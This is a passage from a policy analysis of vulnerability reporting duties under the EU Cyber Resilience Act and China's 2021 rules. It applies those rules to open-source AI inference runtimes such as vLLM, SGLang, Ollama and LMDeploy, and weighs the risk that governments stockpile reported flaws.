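Published accounts disagree about when stewards must start reporting exploited flaws. Sorena, a compliance information website, says their duties became relevant on 11 September 2026 because Article 24 ties them to Article 14. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* may have added to the confusion because it lists stewards beside manufacturers without giving a separate start date for stewards.

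The text of the EU Cyber Resilience Act suggests that reporting duties for open-source software stewards start on 11 December 2027. Article 14 imposes duties only on manufacturers, and stewards have to report only because Article 24(3) extends some of those duties to them. Article 71(2) sets 11 December 2027 as the general start date, with exceptions only for Article 14 and for Chapter IV, which covers the bodies that assess products. Article 24 is in Chapter II, so the general date applies to it. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), updated on 15 October, gives the same date and cites the same article.

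From then on, stewards will have to:

- keep a written security policy that encourages secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities;
- cooperate with the authorities that supervise products, if asked;
- report actively exploited flaws, to the extent that they are involved in developing the software;
- report severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for development, and inform users about them.

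A steward that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its runtime must tell a CSIRT within 24 hours, but Article 24 doesn't require it to tell the people running the software. It must tell them only if someone attacks its development systems, as happened when an intruder published malicious versions of LiteLLM.

Stewards don't face fines, although a drafting error briefly made that unclear. The original Article 64(10) exempted them from the fines in "paragraphs 3 to 9", but the fines for breaking Article 14 are in paragraph 2. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) changed the wording to "paragraphs 2 to 9". A steward whose developers ignored a coordinator, as SGLang's developers did, could have to show an authority its security policy but wouldn't be fined.

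### Which runtimes have a steward

An organisation becomes a steward through its activities and doesn't have to register. Orrick's summary of the guidance gives some rules for telling stewards from manufacturers. A company that charges for open-source software is its manufacturer. A company that offers both a free and a paid version is a steward for the free one. Free software can count as a commercial product if the supplier uses it to make money from other products or services, but selling optional support alone doesn't make it one. An individual who gives software away is outside the Act.

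The table applies these rules to the main programs. The last column is an inference from the guidance, not an official designation.

| Program | Who looks after it | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation | The foundation is probably a steward; Red Hat is the manufacturer of its paid product containing vLLM |
| Ray | PyTorch Foundation, with Anyscale as a main developer | The foundation is probably a steward; Anyscale may be one too |
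| SGLang | LMSYS, a non-profit | Probably a steward |
| LiteLLM | BerriAI, a company that also sells a paid edition | Manufacturer of the paid edition, steward for the free one |
| Ollama | A company of the same name that also sells access to models in its own cloud | Steward, or manufacturer if the free program counts as a way of selling the cloud service |
| LMDeploy | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Possibly a steward |
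| Ferry (the invented example) | One volunteer | Outside the Act |

Whether Ollama is a manufacturer or a steward matters most in practice. If it is a manufacturer, it has had to report exploited flaws since September 2026, and from December 2027 its new products will have to meet the full requirements on default settings and security notices. If it is a steward, it has no duties until December 2027 and light ones afterwards. Ollama's free program can send requests to its paid cloud service, which seems a good argument for treating the company as a manufacturer. But the company could reply that most people use the program only to run models on their own machines.

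Companies that give an open-source project minor support, such as lending SGLang's developers some GPUs, also can't be certain whether they are stewards. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked the Commission to confirm that incidental support doesn't make an organisation a steward, but the final guidance didn't do so. The uncertainty might discourage some companies from helping, though the absence of fines for stewards should limit the effect.

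### The EU platform's first months

ENISA opened the reporting platform on 11 September, the day the duty began. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* reports that companies had to type each notification into a web form, because the first release had no interface for sending them automatically. The platform was available only in English.

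ENISA designed registration so that a company's representative can start reporting before being verified. The representative logs in with a personal EU account and can send up to 20 notifications while the national CSIRT checks that they represent the company. This lets a company that has never used the platform report an attack within 24 hours, but it also leaves room for false reports. Choosing the wrong country's CSIRT can invalidate a notification, and the company then has to file it again.

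The platform calculated the 72-hour deadline as 48 hours after the early warning, although the law counts from the moment the company became aware. If a company sent its warning two hours after learning of an attack, the platform would have marked its next report as overdue 22 hours too early. ENISA said it would correct the calculation in a later release. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page records an upgrade to version 1.3 on 4 November but doesn't say whether it included the correction. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the platform at launch also had no field for the time when a company became aware of an exploited vulnerability. Companies therefore need their own records to prove that they reported on time.

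Only manufacturers can use the platform so far. The Act also lets anyone report a vulnerability voluntarily, including one that nobody has exploited, but ENISA has postponed that function. An operator or researcher who sees an attack on a free runtime has to contact a national CSIRT directly. Nobody has to report attacks on free runtimes yet, so the authorities could hear of them mainly through voluntary reports, and the function would have been useful from the start.

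It will take longer to learn whether the reporting helps. ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's review of the platform are due by September 2028.

### China's rules

China's Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. The internet regulator, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Ministry of Public Security issued them. The provisions apply to companies in China that supply hardware or software, to operators of networks there, and to people who look for or publish vulnerabilities.

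Under Chinese law, a supplier that learns of a flaw in its product must check it and report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days. If the flaw came from another company's component, the supplier must also tell that company. The supplier must then repair the flaw and tell the users who may be affected.

The rules also bar finders from publishing a flaw before the maker has released a fix, unless they have consulted the maker and the two ministries have assessed the case. Finders must not publish tools made to exploit a flaw, or give details of an undisclosed flaw to any organisation or person abroad except the product's maker.

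| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers now, stewards from December 2027 | Suppliers of network products |
| What they report | Exploited flaws and severe incidents | Any flaw they learn of in their products |
| First deadline | 24 hours | Two days |
| First recipient | A national CSIRT and ENISA | The MIIT |
| Publishing before a fix | No limit on researchers | Only after the ministries have assessed the case |
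| Operators | No duty under this Act | Must repair flaws in their own systems promptly |

The last row shows that China's rules apply to operators as well as makers. Like CISA's directive, they require operators to act, but they set no fixed number of days and aren't limited to government systems.

These rules matter for runtimes because Chinese organisations develop some of them, including LMDeploy, and use nearly all of them. Igor Stepansky's demonstration of LMDeploy's request forgery flaw is dated 4 February 2026, and the fix came out on 8 April. If Stepansky reported the flaw in early February and Shanghai AI Laboratory followed the rules, the ministry would have known about it for about two months before any user could install a fix. It is unclear whether a laboratory that gives its software away counts as a supplier under the rules, but they have no equivalent of the EU's exemption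 for open-source software.

The rules can also affect software from other countries. If a company in China joined vLLM's early-notice group because its own product contained vLLM, the rules would require it to report any flaw the group told it about to the ministry within two days. The Chinese government would then know about the flaw during the embargo, although vLLM's team hadn't chosen to tell it.

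A researcher in China who found a flaw in SGLang could tell SGLang's maintainers, because they make the product. If the maintainers didn't answer, the researcher couldn't go to CERT/CC in the United States, as Orca did, because CERT/CC doesn't make SGLang. The researcher could publish the flaw without a fix only after the ministries had assessed it. The researcher could also report it to the ministry, but users abroad might never hear of it.

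In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program, and reported it to the program's maintainers, following the usual practice of coordinated disclosure. China's MIIT suspended a partnership with the cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

### Would governments stockpile the flaws?

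The most serious objection to both laws is that a government could use what it learns to break into other people's systems. In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its Act, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that the reporting duty would give many government agencies access to a live list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and criminals could steal.

This objection is much stronger against China's rules. They require makers to report flaws that attackers may not have found yet, and to do so before a fix exists, when a flaw is most useful for spying. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, concluded in 2023 that reports made to the MIIT also reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 suggested that the rules had probably contributed to an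 increase in attacks by Chinese groups using previously unknown flaws. That evidence is only circumstantial. The increase could have other causes, and Microsoft sells protection against such attacks. But even without proof of misuse, it is reasonable to worry about a law that gives new flaws to a government with an active hacking programme.

The EU's list is less valuable to a spy because at least one attacker already has each flaw on it. Under the Act, authorities may share information about a flaw that has no fix only with those who need it. A CSIRT can delay passing a notification on, for example during coordinated disclosure. If a manufacturer says that spreading the details would create an imminent high risk, ENISA at first gets only an outline. However, the articles on reporting don't include the ban the experts had asked for on member states using notifications for their own intelligence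 work. A flaw that one criminal group has used once could still be very useful to an intelligence service if most users hadn't patched it.

A breach of the platform itself is probably the larger danger in the EU. Details of unpatched flaws in many companies' products would tempt attackers, and a 72-hour notification must describe the general nature of the exploit. The law allows a brief description, and manufacturers of AI software would be wise to keep it short. LMDeploy's advisory showed that an attacker needs little detail to exploit a flaw that takes only one web request.

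### The burden on volunteers

The Act mostly doesn't make volunteers responsible for software they give away, though open-source developers feared it would. The person who maintains Ferry has no duty under it, and neither do people who contribute code to a project that someone else controls.

The indirect burden on maintainers is a more serious concern. From December 2027, every manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell the component's maintainers unless it can confirm that they already know. During an embargo, the maintainers can't say publicly that they know, so several companies may separately report the same flaw to people who already receive more reports than they can read. But a company that writes its own fix must share it, so Ferry's volunteer could receive a tested patch along with the report. Whether the duty helps maintainers will depend largely on how often companies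 write a fix rather than only forward a scanner's output.

The Act also gives commercial users a reason to support the projects they rely on. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they choose components, which can include checking that a component gets regular security updates. A company that builds on SGLang would have trouble explaining why it hadn't noticed that flaws stayed open for months. It could pay someone to fix them or switch to another runtime, and either would put more pressure on the developers than a note from CERT/CC did. But this depends on authorities asking companies how they checked their components, and they are unlikely to start with a small company that has one AI product.

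### Reports that deployers never see

The EU's notifications go to authorities rather than the public. Manufacturers must inform their own users, but a university lab that installed a free runtime with a single command is not a manufacturer's customer. If a reported flaw is already publicly known, ENISA adds it to the European vulnerability database once a fix or workaround is available, in agreement with the manufacturer. Before that, several national authorities could know that attackers were exploiting a runtime while most of its operators did not.

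Anyone can read CISA's KEV catalogue, but CISA depends on others choosing to share evidence of attacks. The EU can require manufacturers to provide that evidence, which should give it a more complete record of attacks over time, at least for commercial products.

The EU could combine these advantages by promptly publishing the product's name, the affected versions and a warning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, without technical details. This could alert other attackers to the flaw, but operators of inference servers who hear of an attack can often close a port or switch off a function the same day.
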